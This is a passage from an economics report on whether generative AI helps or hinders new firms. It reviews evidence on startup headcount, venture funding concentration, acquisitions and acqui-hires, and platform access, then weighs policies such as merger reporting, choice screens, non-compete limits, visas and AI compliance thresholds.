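Product Hunt also ranks each day's launches by users' votes and comments. Teams' share of the daily top ten rose from 50% to 53% after ChatGPT's release, and teams of five or more gained the most. Kim and colleagues conclude that AI makes entry easier but does not replace what several experienced people can do together.

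The ranking is only a rough measure of quality, since a larger team can ask more friends for votes. The top ten also became harder to reach as the number of launches grew. If teams were already more common among the very best products, their share of the top ten would have risen even if nobody's products had changed. The rankings are therefore weak evidence that AI increased teams' advantage, but better evidence that solo founders had not taken over the top ranks by July 2025, when the data end.

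### Raising more money with fewer people

Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026) followed 94,789 American startups founded between 2018 and 2021. They used LinkedIn profiles to measure each startup's staff numbers and to estimate the share of its work just before ChatGPT's release that generative AI could do. They then compared startups in the same industry and state that had higher and lower shares.

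The headline results compare a startup whose work is entirely exposed to AI with one that has no exposure. After ChatGPT's release, the exposed startup would have about 7.5% fewer employees. It would be 21% more likely to receive venture capital and 59% more likely to raise a late-stage round, and it would have raised about 50% more in total. Its programmers would also contribute 64% more code to GitHub, a site for sharing software, although only a fifth of the startups could be matched to that site.

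No real startup is likely to be fully exposed. Gupta and colleagues estimate that employment falls by 3.1% at a startup with median exposure, but they use a median of 40.5%, while their summary statistics give 31%. At 31% exposure, employment would fall by 2.4%, or about a quarter of a job at the average startup with 11 employees. The startup would raise about 13% more in total, compared with 50% more at full exposure.

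Employment fell in the first quarter after ChatGPT's release, which raises some doubt about whether ChatGPT was the cause. Few companies had reorganised around it by then, and technology firms were cutting staff as interest rates rose. The estimates change little when Gupta and colleagues exclude technology industries or startups with earlier venture funding, so a general technology slump is less likely to explain the whole decline. But the earliest version of ChatGPT seems unlikely to have replaced many workers within three months.

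In a wider sample of 464,877 firms, employment fell most at firms up to five years old. At most firms 25 years or older, exposure to AI was associated with slightly higher employment. If that continues, young firms' share of total employment could shrink while their sales grow. New startups may fill the gap, since Gupta and colleagues find no reliable change in total startup employment in exposed markets. Elena Simintzi, a co-author, says in UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Generative AI is changing how startups scale* that the result is more firms but not more jobs.

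Payroll records also show smaller teams at new firms, but only in some industries and places. The 6% fall in first-year headcount that Gusto found comes from two sectors, information and professional services, and Gusto found no significant difference in other industries. The fall was 16% in the San Francisco Bay Area and about 10% in other technology hubs, with no meaningful change elsewhere. Early use of AI could explain this pattern, but so could a weak market for technology workers, and the comparison covers only two years of new firms.

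*AI-Native Firms*, an INSEAD working paper, finds that startups built around AI have 25% fewer employees than other startups of the same age and industry, but similar valuations. Those valuations may partly reflect investors' enthusiasm for AI, so they are weaker evidence of success than revenue would be.

Using AI can also make a startup less attractive to investors. Impink and Wright, in *Can startups generate a competitive advantage with AI tools*, find that software startups using generative AI to develop products raised 15% less than similar ones that did not. The difference was larger in markets with many other adopters. Startups that aimed at broad markets and adopted AI within six months of its release raised 30% more. These results fit the argument that AI makes products easier to copy, and they suggest that the fundraising gains Gupta and colleagues found may not last once every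 startup uses the same tools.

### Too early to measure survival

The Census Bureau's firm counts stop in March 2023, so they can't yet show how many firms founded after ChatGPT's release survived even one year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has newer survival figures, but they cover establishments rather than firms.

For the small minority of firms with venture capital, follow-up funding is a rough measure of how well they are doing. In PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor* (2026), 12.1% of American AI companies that raised their first venture round in 2025 had raised a second by the end of June 2026, compared with 6.9% of other companies. Getting more money sooner may keep AI startups open longer, but a company with plenty of cash can survive for years without a business that works.

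The most important figures, on survival and growth, will come later. If AI mainly makes it cheaper to test ideas, more new firms should close in their first two years, and those that remain should grow faster than earlier survivors did. If AI mostly adds consultants and online sellers who don't plan to expand, survival could be high and growth low.

### Who receives the venture money

A few companies now receive most American venture capital. In the first quarter of 2026, five companies raised $195.6 billion, according to PitchBook-NVCA. Rounds of at least $100 million made up 87.5% of the money invested in the first half of the year, up from about 67% in 2025 and 56% in 2024.

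The amounts give a different impression from the shares. The table uses half of each earlier year's total for comparison, calculated from PitchBook-NVCA's figures.

| US venture investment | Half of 2024 | Half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies | $108 billion | $160 billion | $413 billion |
| Rounds of $100 million or more | $60 billion | $107 billion | $361 billion |
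| Rounds below $100 million | $47 billion | $53 billion | $51 billion |
| Companies outside AI | $50 billion | $55 billion | $57 billion |

Smaller rounds lost share of venture capital because giant rounds grew, but the money for ordinary startups did not disappear. The number of companies raising venture capital for the first time was on course for a record of more than 10,000 in 2026. Still, ordinary startups might have raised more without the giant rounds, and inflation has reduced what the same sum buys.

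Much of the concentrated money goes to young firms. In the third quarter of 2026, half of all venture capital worldwide went to companies founded since 2022, according to International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026). A record 27 companies raised $1 billion or more and together took about a third of the total. A few new firms can therefore grow extremely fast even when funding is concentrated, but the concentration is a worse sign for startups that need many years of funding and have no AI product.

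The typical AI deal is still small. OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* puts the median at $5 million worldwide, compared with an average of $35.8 million. The five largest deals of 2025 made up about a quarter of all venture investment in AI.

### How often larger companies buy AI startups

In *Competition in the age of AI*, the OECD reports that large incumbents often acquire AI startups. The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz counts about 5,700 acquisitions of AI companies from 2020 to 2025. Only 21% had a disclosed price, and most of the others probably brought small teams into larger companies. Deals without a disclosed price rose from 398 in 2020 to 1,271 in 2025.

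The consultancy Accenture made the most purchases, with 21, followed by Apple with 17. Together they account for less than 1% of the total, so a handful of technology giants are not buying up most AI startups. The giants could still be buying the most important ones, which a count wouldn't show.

Startup acquisitions in general are also rising. Carta's *For startups seeking an exit in 2026, AI-powered growth is the difference* reports that 421 companies using its share-management software were acquired in the first half of 2026, 16% more than a year earlier and the most for any first half. The increase may mean that buyers are removing competitors, or that there are more startups to buy.

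Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, shows that a startup can grow fast and still lose its independence. Investors valued its parent company at $9.9 billion in 2025. SpaceX, which had already merged with the AI developer xAI, announced in 2026 that it would buy the four-year-old Cursor for $60 billion. But Anthropic and OpenAI have confidentially filed to go public, so some of the most valuable AI startups may remain independent.

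### Hiring a startup's leaders without buying the company

A large company can also license a startup's technology and hire its leading staff without buying the company. Google did this in July 2025 with Windsurf, another maker of AI coding software, after OpenAI's talks to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion failed. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, a co-founder and some of its researchers. Reuters reported that Google would pay $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the technology and take no stake in the company.

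When Google hired the people who led Windsurf's research, most of the startup's roughly 250 employees stayed, and it kept its product and customers. Three days later Cognition, a rival startup, agreed to buy what remained, including the brand and the software. Cognition has kept growing and was valued at $26 billion by mid-2026. Google's hiring therefore did not end the product, and part of Windsurf strengthened another independent startup.

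Windsurf's employees were fortunate that a buyer appeared so quickly. If founders and star researchers can leave with most of a startup's value, other employees have less reason to accept shares instead of a higher salary. That would make it harder for future founders to hire.

Such deals can also escape merger review, which usually applies only when one company gains control of another, as Tech Policy Press' *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure* explains. They are hard to see in business statistics too, because the Census Bureau would count the remaining company as an independent firm even if its most valuable employees had left.

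### Buying a rival to stop it

Suppose a company earns $100 million a year in profit from a product, and a startup is developing a better one. If the startup succeeds, it will earn $30 million a year and the older company's profit will fall to $60 million. The older company would lose $40 million a year, more than the startup would gain, because competition also lowers prices. The older company can therefore offer the startup's owners more than their business is worth on its own and still profit by shelving the new product.

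The best evidence that companies buy competing projects to shut them down comes from the drug industry, where regulators' records make it possible to follow individual projects. Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma found in *Killer Acquisitions* (2021) that acquired projects were nearly a quarter less likely to continue in development when the buyer already sold a similar drug than when it did not. They estimate that 5.3–7.4% of the acquisitions they studied were intended to stop a competing product. Software companies differ from drug companies in important ways. For example, if a buyer shelves a coding tool, the people who built it can often build another.

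In *Acquisitions and their effect on start-up innovation*, Berger, Calligaris and colleagues (2025) examined purchases of startups across industries in 60 countries from 2001 to 2021. The startups tended to be highly innovative before the sale and patented less afterwards, and the buyers' patenting did not rise to match. Berger and colleagues see this as a reason for concern about competition. But founders may choose to sell when their most inventive work is done, in which case patenting would have fallen even without a sale.

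### Whether investors avoid a giant's territory

Sai Krishna Kamepalli, Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales explain in *Kill Zone* (2020) how the expectation that a large company will buy a startup could discourage investment in it. Suppose a new photo app is better than a large social network's own camera. Users who expect the network to buy the app and add its features may not bother to switch. The app then has fewer users, so the network can buy it for less, and investors who expect a low price have less reason to fund it.

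Sai Krishna Kamepalli, Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales studied nine large purchases of software companies by Google and Facebook. Over the next three years, venture investment in similar startups fell by more than 40% relative to software as a whole. But nine is a small sample, and investment might have fallen anyway if the companies were bought when their markets were near a peak. Tiago Prado and Johannes Bauer examined several hundred purchases by large technology companies and found that venture funding in the same field rose for a few quarters. The evidence that these purchases generally reduce investment in similar startups is therefore weak, though investors may avoid a particular product that a dominant firm has already copied or bought.

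The main argument for acquisitions is that they encourage people to found companies. In the earlier example of free entry, an attempt was worth $100,000 but cost $150,000. If the founder also has a 10% chance of selling the company for $500,000, the attempt is worth $150,000 and breaks even. Gordon Phillips and Alexei Zhdanov found that venture investment tends to rise after takeovers become more common or laws make them easier, which supports this argument.

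Sales of startups can thus raise the entry rate while reducing the number of startups that challenge older firms. The harm depends on the buyer, because a startup sold to its main rival stops being a competitor, while one sold to a company in another industry may use its new owner's money to compete harder.

### When the model supplier sells a competing product

Windsurf also shows how a startup can depend on a supplier that competes with it. Windsurf let its users write code with Anthropic's Claude. In early 2025 Anthropic introduced its own coding product, Claude Code. That June, while OpenAI was expected to buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut most of the startup's direct access to Claude. Windsurf's chief executive said the company got less than five days' notice.

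Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, which was then expected to buy Windsurf. Windsurf could still reach the models through other companies, but had less capacity for its users. Anthropic restored direct access after Cognition agreed to buy Windsurf instead. The case shows that a supplier can quickly restrict a customer that matters to a competitor, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic wanted to drive Windsurf out of the market. Anthropic's stated reason was Windsurf's expected owner, and access resumed when that changed.

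Cursor's growth is evidence against the strongest version of this worry. Cursor relied on models from Anthropic and OpenAI while both sold competing coding products, yet its value rose about sixfold in roughly a year. Its ability to switch between suppliers and a rapidly growing market both helped. A startup that needs one particular model has less protection, especially if its supplier can sell a similar product at a price that leaves the startup no margin.

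The risk is greatest for products that add little to the model itself. If a startup's only product summarises documents, the company that supplies its model can add the same feature to a chatbot. A startup that also handles a hospital's records, approvals and old computer systems is harder to replace. Founders may respond by choosing markets that need more local knowledge, which could spread startups across more industries but slow their growth.

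### Whether employment is still the right measure

Economists often judge startups by how many people they employ, partly because payroll records cover nearly every employer. Headcount is a less useful measure if a startup can increase its sales without hiring. Walker (2026), in *Startups Grow Faster With Fewer Employees Than Ever*, reports that startups built around AI are growing at record speed with smaller teams, but are spending as much as before because money that once paid salaries now buys AI tokens.

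Sales per employee can exaggerate a startup's success. Suppose two startups each sell $10 million of software a year. One has 40 employees and spends $1 million on AI and other purchases. The other has 10 employees and spends $6 million. The smaller startup has four times the sales per employee. But its value added, meaning sales minus what it buys from other firms, is $4 million, compared with $9 million at the larger one. Its value added is less than twice as high per employee and less than half as high in total.

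Young firms' share of value added would therefore be a better measure of whether they are gaining on older ones. Counting how many of an industry's largest sellers are less than ten years old would also directly measure whether newcomers displace incumbents. Researchers would also need to follow startups after they are sold, to separate products that continue under a new owner from those that disappear.

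Employment is still the right measure of how many people share in a startup's growth through wages and how easily workers can change employers. Young firms might increase their share of value added while employing a smaller share of workers, in which case competition would recover but the job market would not.

AI's effects on startup growth may also take time to appear. In *Mapping AI into Production*, a field experiment with 515 high-growth startups, founders who learned how other companies had reorganised around AI found 44% more uses for it. If even fast-growing startups had missed so many uses, their current size is a poor guide to how large they will become or how many people they will need.

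## What policies the evidence supports

Most proposals for keeping an AI economy open to new firms target large technology companies, but the best evidence on firm entry concerns what employees are allowed to do after leaving a job and what they lose by leaving. Few studies on either subject count new firms. Most measure an earlier step, such as whether inventors change employers or customers try another search engine.

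### Merger control

A competition authority can block a purchase only if it learns of it in time. In 2026, American companies must report mergers above $133.9 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026). Many startups sell for less. Thomas Wollmann found in *Stealth Consolidation* (2019) that when Congress raised the threshold to $50 million in 2001, mergers between competitors became more common among the newly exempt deals. This suggests that requiring companies to report mergers deters some purchases of rivals, though Wollmann did not measure whether the requirement leads more people to start firms.

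The rules also miss licence-and-hire deals like the one Google made with Windsurf. In December 2025 Nvidia made a $20 billion deal of this kind with the chip designer Groq (Shannon 2026, *Reverse Acqui-Hires and the Quiet Consolidation of Big Tech*). The companies apparently filed no merger report because Nvidia bought no shares or assets, according to HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026).

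Such a deal can be very similar to a purchase. Microsoft paid the startup Inflection $620 million for a licence and $30 million for a promise not to sue Microsoft for hiring its staff. Inflection used the money to pay off its investors, according to American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector*.

American rules already require the authorities to look past a deal's form if the companies chose it to avoid reporting. But that purpose is hard to prove, because a buyer may have other reasons to prefer a licence, such as avoiding the startup's debts. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced an inquiry into these deals in January 2026, as Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal note in a letter urging the FTC and the Justice Department, which share merger review, to review them. WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026) lists new reporting rules among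 the FTC's options. A rule covering any large company that licenses a startup's main technology and hires most of its developers would avoid arguments about motive.

Investors object that stricter review makes startups harder to sell, which discourages founders. How much it discourages them depends on how many sales the review stops. In the earlier example, a 10% chance of selling a company for $500,000 made an attempt worth $50,000 more. A ban on all sales would remove that $50,000. If regulators instead blocked only sales to direct competitors, and these were one sale in ten, an attempt would be worth only $1,000 less, assuming the next-best buyer paid $400,000. The loss would be larger if slow reviews scared off other buyers too.

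Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026) reports a much lighter federal filing burden in the United States, while Colorado and Washington now require their own filings for some deals. The European Commission encourages national authorities to refer small licence-and-hire deals to it, but since a court ruling in 2024 they can refer only deals that their own laws let them review. Küsters and Kullas propose fast-track reviews of major AI partnerships, because a traditional competition investigation takes three to five years, during which the market can change several times.

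### Defaults and choice screens

Most people keep the search engine or assistant that comes with their device, so they may never try a newcomer's product. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) tested several remedies on 2,354 American desktop users, nearly all of whom used Google. When the researchers made Google users choose a search engine, only 1.2% switched to Microsoft's Bing. In another group, 58% switched to Bing for two weeks in return for $10, and a third of those kept it when they could choose freely.

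Another group could earn $10 by making Bing their default for two days. Of those who accepted, 46% were still using it two months later. Some had come to prefer it, but slightly more said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy to.

Allcott and colleagues then used a model fitted to these results to compare policies.

| Policy in the model | Change in Bing's market share | Effect on users |
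|---|---|---|
| Choice screen when people install Google's Chrome browser | +1.3 points | Small gain |
| Bing as the default on every browser | +39 points | Loss worth $73 a person each year |
| Bing as the first default, with a choice screen later | About +15 points | Almost none |
| Google shares its search and click data with Bing | Very small | Very small |

Choice screens do little because most Google users think they prefer Google and have never tested that belief. The delayed choice screen works better because people try the alternative before choosing. The experiment covered only desktop computers and two established search engines, so a new AI assistant on a phone might gain more or less than Bing did. But the experiment still gives regulators a good reason to favour remedies that get people to try a rival product over ones that only list it.

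### The Google cases

American courts have restricted Google's conduct but have not broken up the company. In 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. According to the Department of Justice, his remedies bar exclusive contracts for Google's search engine, browser and Gemini app, and require Google to share some search data with competitors. Bloomberg Law's *Google Must Limit Default Contracts to One Year, Judge Rules* (2025) reports that contracts making Google's search engine or AI app the default must come up for renegotiation every year.

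But Google can still pay to be the default. Sharma (2026), in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*, expects the contract limits to achieve little because no competitor can outbid Google. Soon after the final judgment, Apple agreed to build Google's Gemini into Siri. Sharma, whose research a competitor of Google helped fund, expects more from the data sharing and a rule that lets rivals license Google's search results. In the first year, rivals may use those results for up to 40% of their queries.

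The results from Allcott and colleagues suggest that policymakers should expect less from data sharing. They estimate that Google's data would raise the rate at which Bing's users click on a result from 23.5% to 24.8% for queries new to Bing. The estimate relies on strong assumptions. A startup would probably gain more than Bing, because the benefit of extra data shrinks as a company gets more of it.

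Both sides have appealed and asked the court to hear the case as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Google argues that it won its position by competing on the merits. The states want a ban on paying for default placement, as Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* reports.

A second case concerns the tools used to sell advertising space on websites. The government wanted Google to sell its ad exchange and the software that publishers use with it, arguing that Google could otherwise keep exploiting its control of the whole chain (Montoya, 2026, *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*). In September 2026, Judge Leonie Brinkema refused to order the sale and instead required Google to change its conduct (ABC News, 2026, *Judge orders changes to Google's digital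 ads business*).

Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, argues that both judges let Google keep the means it used to break the law. Vaheesan's institute filed briefs supporting the government in both cases. A breakup might have helped publishers and competing advertising firms, but it is hard to see how it would have changed entry in most of the economy.

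### Rules for platforms and cloud companies

The European Union's Digital Markets Act sets rules in advance for companies it designates as gatekeepers. For example, they must let users move their data and change defaults, and they may not rank their own products above competitors'. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) reports that more than 40 companies, mostly small and medium-sized, have built on the new ways to transfer data, and that use of smaller browsers surged after choice screens appeared.

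The Commission is judging its own law after only two years, and 40 companies are few for a whole continent. The surge in browser use fits the small effect in Allcott and colleagues' model, because a browser with 1% of the market can double its users while the leader loses very few. The review says that only gatekeepers bear compliance costs, though it concedes that users also face more screens and prompts. Some gatekeepers want the EU to repeal the law.

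The European Commission applied the Digital Markets Act to cloud computing for the first time on 8 December 2026, in *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*. Amazon and Microsoft have six months to comply, and fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. But Kirkwood (2026) notes in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* that few of the law's articles were written with the cloud in mind. According to Faisal (2026), in *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers*, Amazon plans to challenge the decision in court, and Microsoft objects that the Commission left out Google.

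Exit fees are one reason customers stay with a cloud company. A startup that stores 500 terabytes and must pay nine cents per gigabyte to move them would owe $45,000 to leave. If it switched to a competitor that charges $1,000 a month less, it would need nearly four years to recover that fee. Another EU law, the Data Act, bans such fees from January 2027.

An older rule of this kind did help customers. In 1993, American businesses gained the right to keep their toll-free numbers when they switched phone companies. Brian Viard found in *Do Switching Costs Make Markets More or Less Competitive?* (2007) that AT&T then cut its margins on the affected contracts.

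Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) writes separate rules for each company it designates. It imposed three rules on Google in June 2026, according to its *Promoting competition and innovation in digital markets*. They cover the use of publishers' content in AI answers, the fair ranking of businesses and data portability, as Steptoe's *The Tiger Awakes* explains. In October the CMA published a proposed decision on whether to designate Microsoft in business software.

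For cloud services, the CMA instead accepted voluntary commitments from Amazon and Microsoft to lower exit fees and make switching easier, according to Steptoe's *UK Competition and Markets Authority Accepts Voluntary Commitments*. Macfarlanes asks in *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* whether the CMA is using its powers too little. The CMA's defence in *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) is that it picks the quickest and most proportionate approach to each problem. Voluntary commitments may take effect sooner, but if Amazon or Microsoft breaks them, the companies harmed can't enforce them in court, as they could with formal rules.

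### Access to data, computing power and open models

Banking offers the best evidence that data portability brings in new firms. Many countries now make banks share a customer's transaction records with another company if the customer asks. In *Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry*, Tania Babina, Greg Buchak and colleagues found that venture investment in financial technology rose by roughly half after countries adopted such policies. Some countries may have adopted them because the industry was already growing quickly, so the policies may not explain the whole increase.

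Data portability only partly solves the new lender's problem. With a borrower's permission, the lender can see that person's history, but not the bank's record of how thousands of similar borrowers repaid. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a data-sharing rule in 2024 and began reconsidering it in 2025.

Küsters and Kullas suggest applying the same idea to AI, so that people could switch assistants without losing their chatbot conversations. The case for this is still theoretical, and the change would create a privacy risk, because a user could hand over years of private conversations to a fraudulent app at once.

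Public computing would help developers who can't afford their own chips. An American pilot, the National AI Research Resource, has offered researchers computing time since 2024, and the European Union's "AI factories" also serve startups. But a cluster of 10,000 chips at $30,000 each would cost $300 million before buildings and power, and would have about 3% as many chips as Meta planned to own by the end of 2024. It could support university research and specialised models, but not a new competitor at the frontier. It would do little for most founders, who pay to use other companies' models.

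Governments can also choose not to restrict open-weight models, which costs them almost nothing. The OECD says open development lowers entry costs and puts pressure on the leading companies' prices. The objection is about safety, since developers can't recall weights once people have downloaded them, and users can remove a model's safeguards. The EU's AI Act exempts many open models from some duties, but not those it classes as a systemic risk. The largest open models, which put the most pressure on the leading companies, probably fall in that class.

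### Non-compete clauses

A non-compete clause stops an employee from joining or starting a competing firm for some time after leaving. It blocks some founders directly. It also slows the spread of know-how, and Akcigit and Ates consider this slowdown the main cause of declining dynamism.

Michigan began to enforce non-compete clauses in 1985, apparently by accident, when it repealed an old antitrust law. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming found in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009) that inventors there became about 8% less likely to change employers, relative to inventors in states that still did not enforce them. Hawaii banned the clauses for technology workers in 2015. In *Locked In?* (2022), Natarajan Balasubramanian and colleagues found that job changes then rose by 11% and new hires' pay by 4%.

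The effect on startups is less certain. Jessica Jeffers used several changes in state law in *The Impact of Restricting Labor Mobility on Corporate Investment and Entrepreneurship* (2024) and found that stricter enforcement of non-competes reduced the number of new firms in industries that depend on employees' knowledge. But Gerald Carlino used the Michigan change in *Do Non-Compete Covenants Influence State Startup Activity?* (2021) and found essentially no effect on the overall startup rate. Both results can be right if non-competes matter for software founders but not for people who open restaurants.

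Non-compete clauses also have benefits. Jeffers found that existing firms in knowledge-intensive industries invested more when enforcement became stricter, presumably because they worried less about losing staff. Evan Starr, Natarajan Balasubramanian and Mariko Sakakibara found in *Screening Spinouts?* (2018) that where enforcement is strict, fewer employees leave to found a firm in the same industry, but their firms start larger and survive more often. A ban would therefore probably add some weaker startups as well as strong ones.

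The FTC tried to ban nearly all non-competes in 2024 and estimated that this would raise the number of new firms by 2.7%, or more than 8,500 a year. That would lift an entry rate of 9% to about 9.2%. Business groups sued, a federal court in Texas struck down the rule before it took effect, and the FTC dropped its appeal in September 2025.

State laws on noncompete clauses now differ widely. California has long refused to enforce them, while Florida passed a law in 2025 that allows them to last up to four years for some well-paid employees. The evidence supports limiting them, mainly because workers can then change jobs more freely and earn more. Limits probably increase firm entry in technology but have only a small effect on it nationally.

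### Patents and research grants

A 1956 antitrust settlement made the telephone company Bell license all its existing patents for free. Martin Watzinger and colleagues found in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020) that other inventors then built much more on Bell's technology. This didn't happen in telephone equipment, where Bell still kept competitors out of the market, so access to knowledge helped only where newcomers could also sell their products.

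Weakening all patents could hurt the firms the change is meant to help. The US patent office assigns applications to examiners roughly at random, and some examiners are stricter than others. Joan Farre-Mensa, Deepak Hegde and Alexander Ljungqvist used this variation in *What Is a Patent Worth?* (2020) to compare similar startups that did and did not receive their first patent. Five years later, those with a patent had grown considerably more in employment and sales. Together, the two studies support compulsory licensing for a dominant firm that has broken antitrust law, but not weaker patents for everyone.

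Small early grants have some of the best evidence of any policy here. In *Financing Innovation* (2017), Sabrina Howell compared firms that narrowly won US Department of Energy grants with firms that narrowly missed them. A first grant of about $150,000 roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital, from about 10% to 19%. Later grants of about $1 million had little effect, and many successful firms did not apply for them. This fits the argument that founders most need money to find out whether an idea works. But Howell studied firms that already existed, so the grants may help startups grow without raising the entry rate.

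### Health insurance, licences and visas

Many Americans get health insurance from their employer, so founding a firm can mean losing it. At 65, nearly everyone qualifies for Medicare, the public insurance programme. Robert Fairlie, Kanika Kapur and Susan Gates found in *Is Employer-Based Health Insurance a Barrier to Entrepreneurship?* (2011) that the share of working men who own a business rises from about 25% just before age 65 to 28% just after, with no similar jump at other ages. The result covers older men and includes businesses without employees, so it shows that the barrier exists but not how much it lowers the employer entry rate.

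In 2021, Congress increased health insurance subsidies for people without employer coverage. It let the increase expire at the end of 2025, which made it more expensive for some founders to leave a job. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that making the increase permanent would cost about $350 billion over ten years, which is far too much to spend just to raise firm entry.

Insurance against failure can have a similar effect at lower cost. In 2002 France began to let unemployed people who start a business keep their benefits while the business earns little. Johan Hombert and colleagues found in *Can Unemployment Insurance Spur Entrepreneurial Activity?* (2020) that many more firms opened, and that the new firms survived and grew about as well as earlier ones, although some of their jobs came at the expense of existing firms. Such insurance would be useful if AI puts more people out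 of work.

Occupational licences, which many states require of hairdressers and electricians, add training costs and delays. Marek Zapletal used Census records in *The Effects of Occupational Licensing* (2014) and found that stricter licensing significantly reduced both entry and exit but changed neither prices nor the number of practitioners. Looser rules would raise measured dynamism without necessarily lowering prices. Licensed workers usually oppose such changes, and the safety argument for licensing electricians or nurses is strong. Recognising other states' licences is an easier reform, and more than 20 states have adopted some version since Arizona did in 2019.

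Immigration can raise firm entry in two ways. Immigrants found firms at a rate about 80% higher than people born in the United States, according to *Immigration and Entrepreneurship in the United States* (2022) by Pierre Azoulay, Benjamin Jones, Daniel Kim and Javier Miranda. They also add to the labour force. Another 500,000 working-age immigrants a year would add 0.25% a year to a working-age population of about 200 million. Based on Karahan and colleagues' state-level estimate, that would raise the entry rate by about 0.3 percentage points, though this is only a rough guide to the national effect.

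Founders respond to visa rules. Saerom Lee and Britta Glennon found in *The Effect of Immigration Policy on Founding Location Choice* (2023) that immigrants living in the United States became 69% more likely to start a firm in Canada after Canada created a visa for startup founders in 2013. The United States has no equivalent visa, and in September 2025 a presidential proclamation put a $100,000 fee on many new petitions for skilled workers, initially for a year. Large companies can pay that fee much more easily than startups can. Supporters of such limits argue that visas let companies replace American workers with cheaper ones.

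### The cost of complying with AI rules

A safety rule that cost every AI developer $400,000 a year would take 0.02% of revenue from a company with $2 billion in sales and 20% from one with $2 million. Such compliance costs can reduce entry. After Europe's privacy law took effect in 2018, about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared and the entry of new apps fell by half, according to *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022) by Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel. They did not put a value on the privacy that users gained, so the results don't show that the law was a mistake.

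One answer is to exempt small companies. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, covers only developers that train models with very large amounts of computing, and it puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's AI Act sets lower maximum fines for small firms and gives them priority in supervised testing programmes.

But thresholds can discourage growth. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found that unusually many French firms stop just short of 50 employees, where additional labour rules begin. A threshold of $500 million in revenue distorts far fewer decisions, because few startups get near it.

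The argument against size exemptions is that a small company can build a dangerous model. If its model helps someone attack a hospital's computers, the patients suffer as much as they would if a large company had built it. A $5 million safety test pays for itself if it cuts the chance of a $50 billion disaster by one in 10,000. For the most serious risks, a threshold based on what a model can do therefore makes more sense than one based on the company's staff or revenue. Computing power can serve as a rough substitute for measuring what the model can do.

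Lawmakers can also reduce the total cost by requiring a model's developer, rather than every startup that rents it, to test the model itself. If 1,000 startups each spend $50,000 checking the same model for the same dangers, they spend $50 million, while the developer could do the job once for $5 million. Startups would still have to check their own uses, such as whether a hiring tool treats applicants fairly, but most new businesses would have little to do.

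### Policies that make sense whichever position is right

Some of these policies would help whether AI favours large firms, makes entry cheaper or matters less than population growth. Others are worth their cost in only one of these cases, and a few have little evidence behind them.

| Policy | When it makes sense | Evidence on new firms |
|---|---|---|
| More visas for founders and skilled workers | Whichever position is right | Good, but the national effect is uncertain |
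| Limits on non-competes | Whichever position is right | Mixed, though good on job changes |
| Small early research grants | Whichever position is right | Good on growth, little on entry |
| Recognition of other states' licences | Whichever position is right | Moderate |
| Benefits for unemployed founders | Whichever position is right | Good, from France |
| Reporting of licence-and-hire deals | Whichever position is right, since it costs little | Indirect |
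| Rules on defaults and self-preferencing | If control of customers keeps newcomers out | Good on switching, little on entry |
| Cloud switching rules | If a few suppliers can raise prices | Indirect |
| Breaking up dominant companies | If a few suppliers can raise prices and conduct rules fail | Weak |
| Public computing for startups | If computing costs keep developers out | Theory only |
| Portable chatbot conversations | If the data loop is strong | Theory only |
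| Subsidy of about 3% for firms that use AI | If Firooz and colleagues' model is right | Theory only |

The policies that make sense in every case would raise the entry rate only modestly. The estimated effects for non-competes and for 500,000 more immigrants add up to about half a percentage point, while the entry rate is about four points below its 1980 level. If slower population growth caused most of the decline, no competition policy will close that gap.

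Timing matters most for policies that depend on one position being correct. The OECD warns that early action may hamper innovation, while late action may come after concentration has become hard to undo. Which mistake is worse depends on whether a government can reverse it. An agency can drop a reporting rule that proves useless, but a court can't easily put a company back together after a breakup. This favours collecting information now and waiting for stronger evidence before breaking up companies.

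Mergers are the main exception, because waiting can't be undone either. Before a deal closes, an authority can stop a large company from taking over a startup's team, but it can't order the engineers back two years later.
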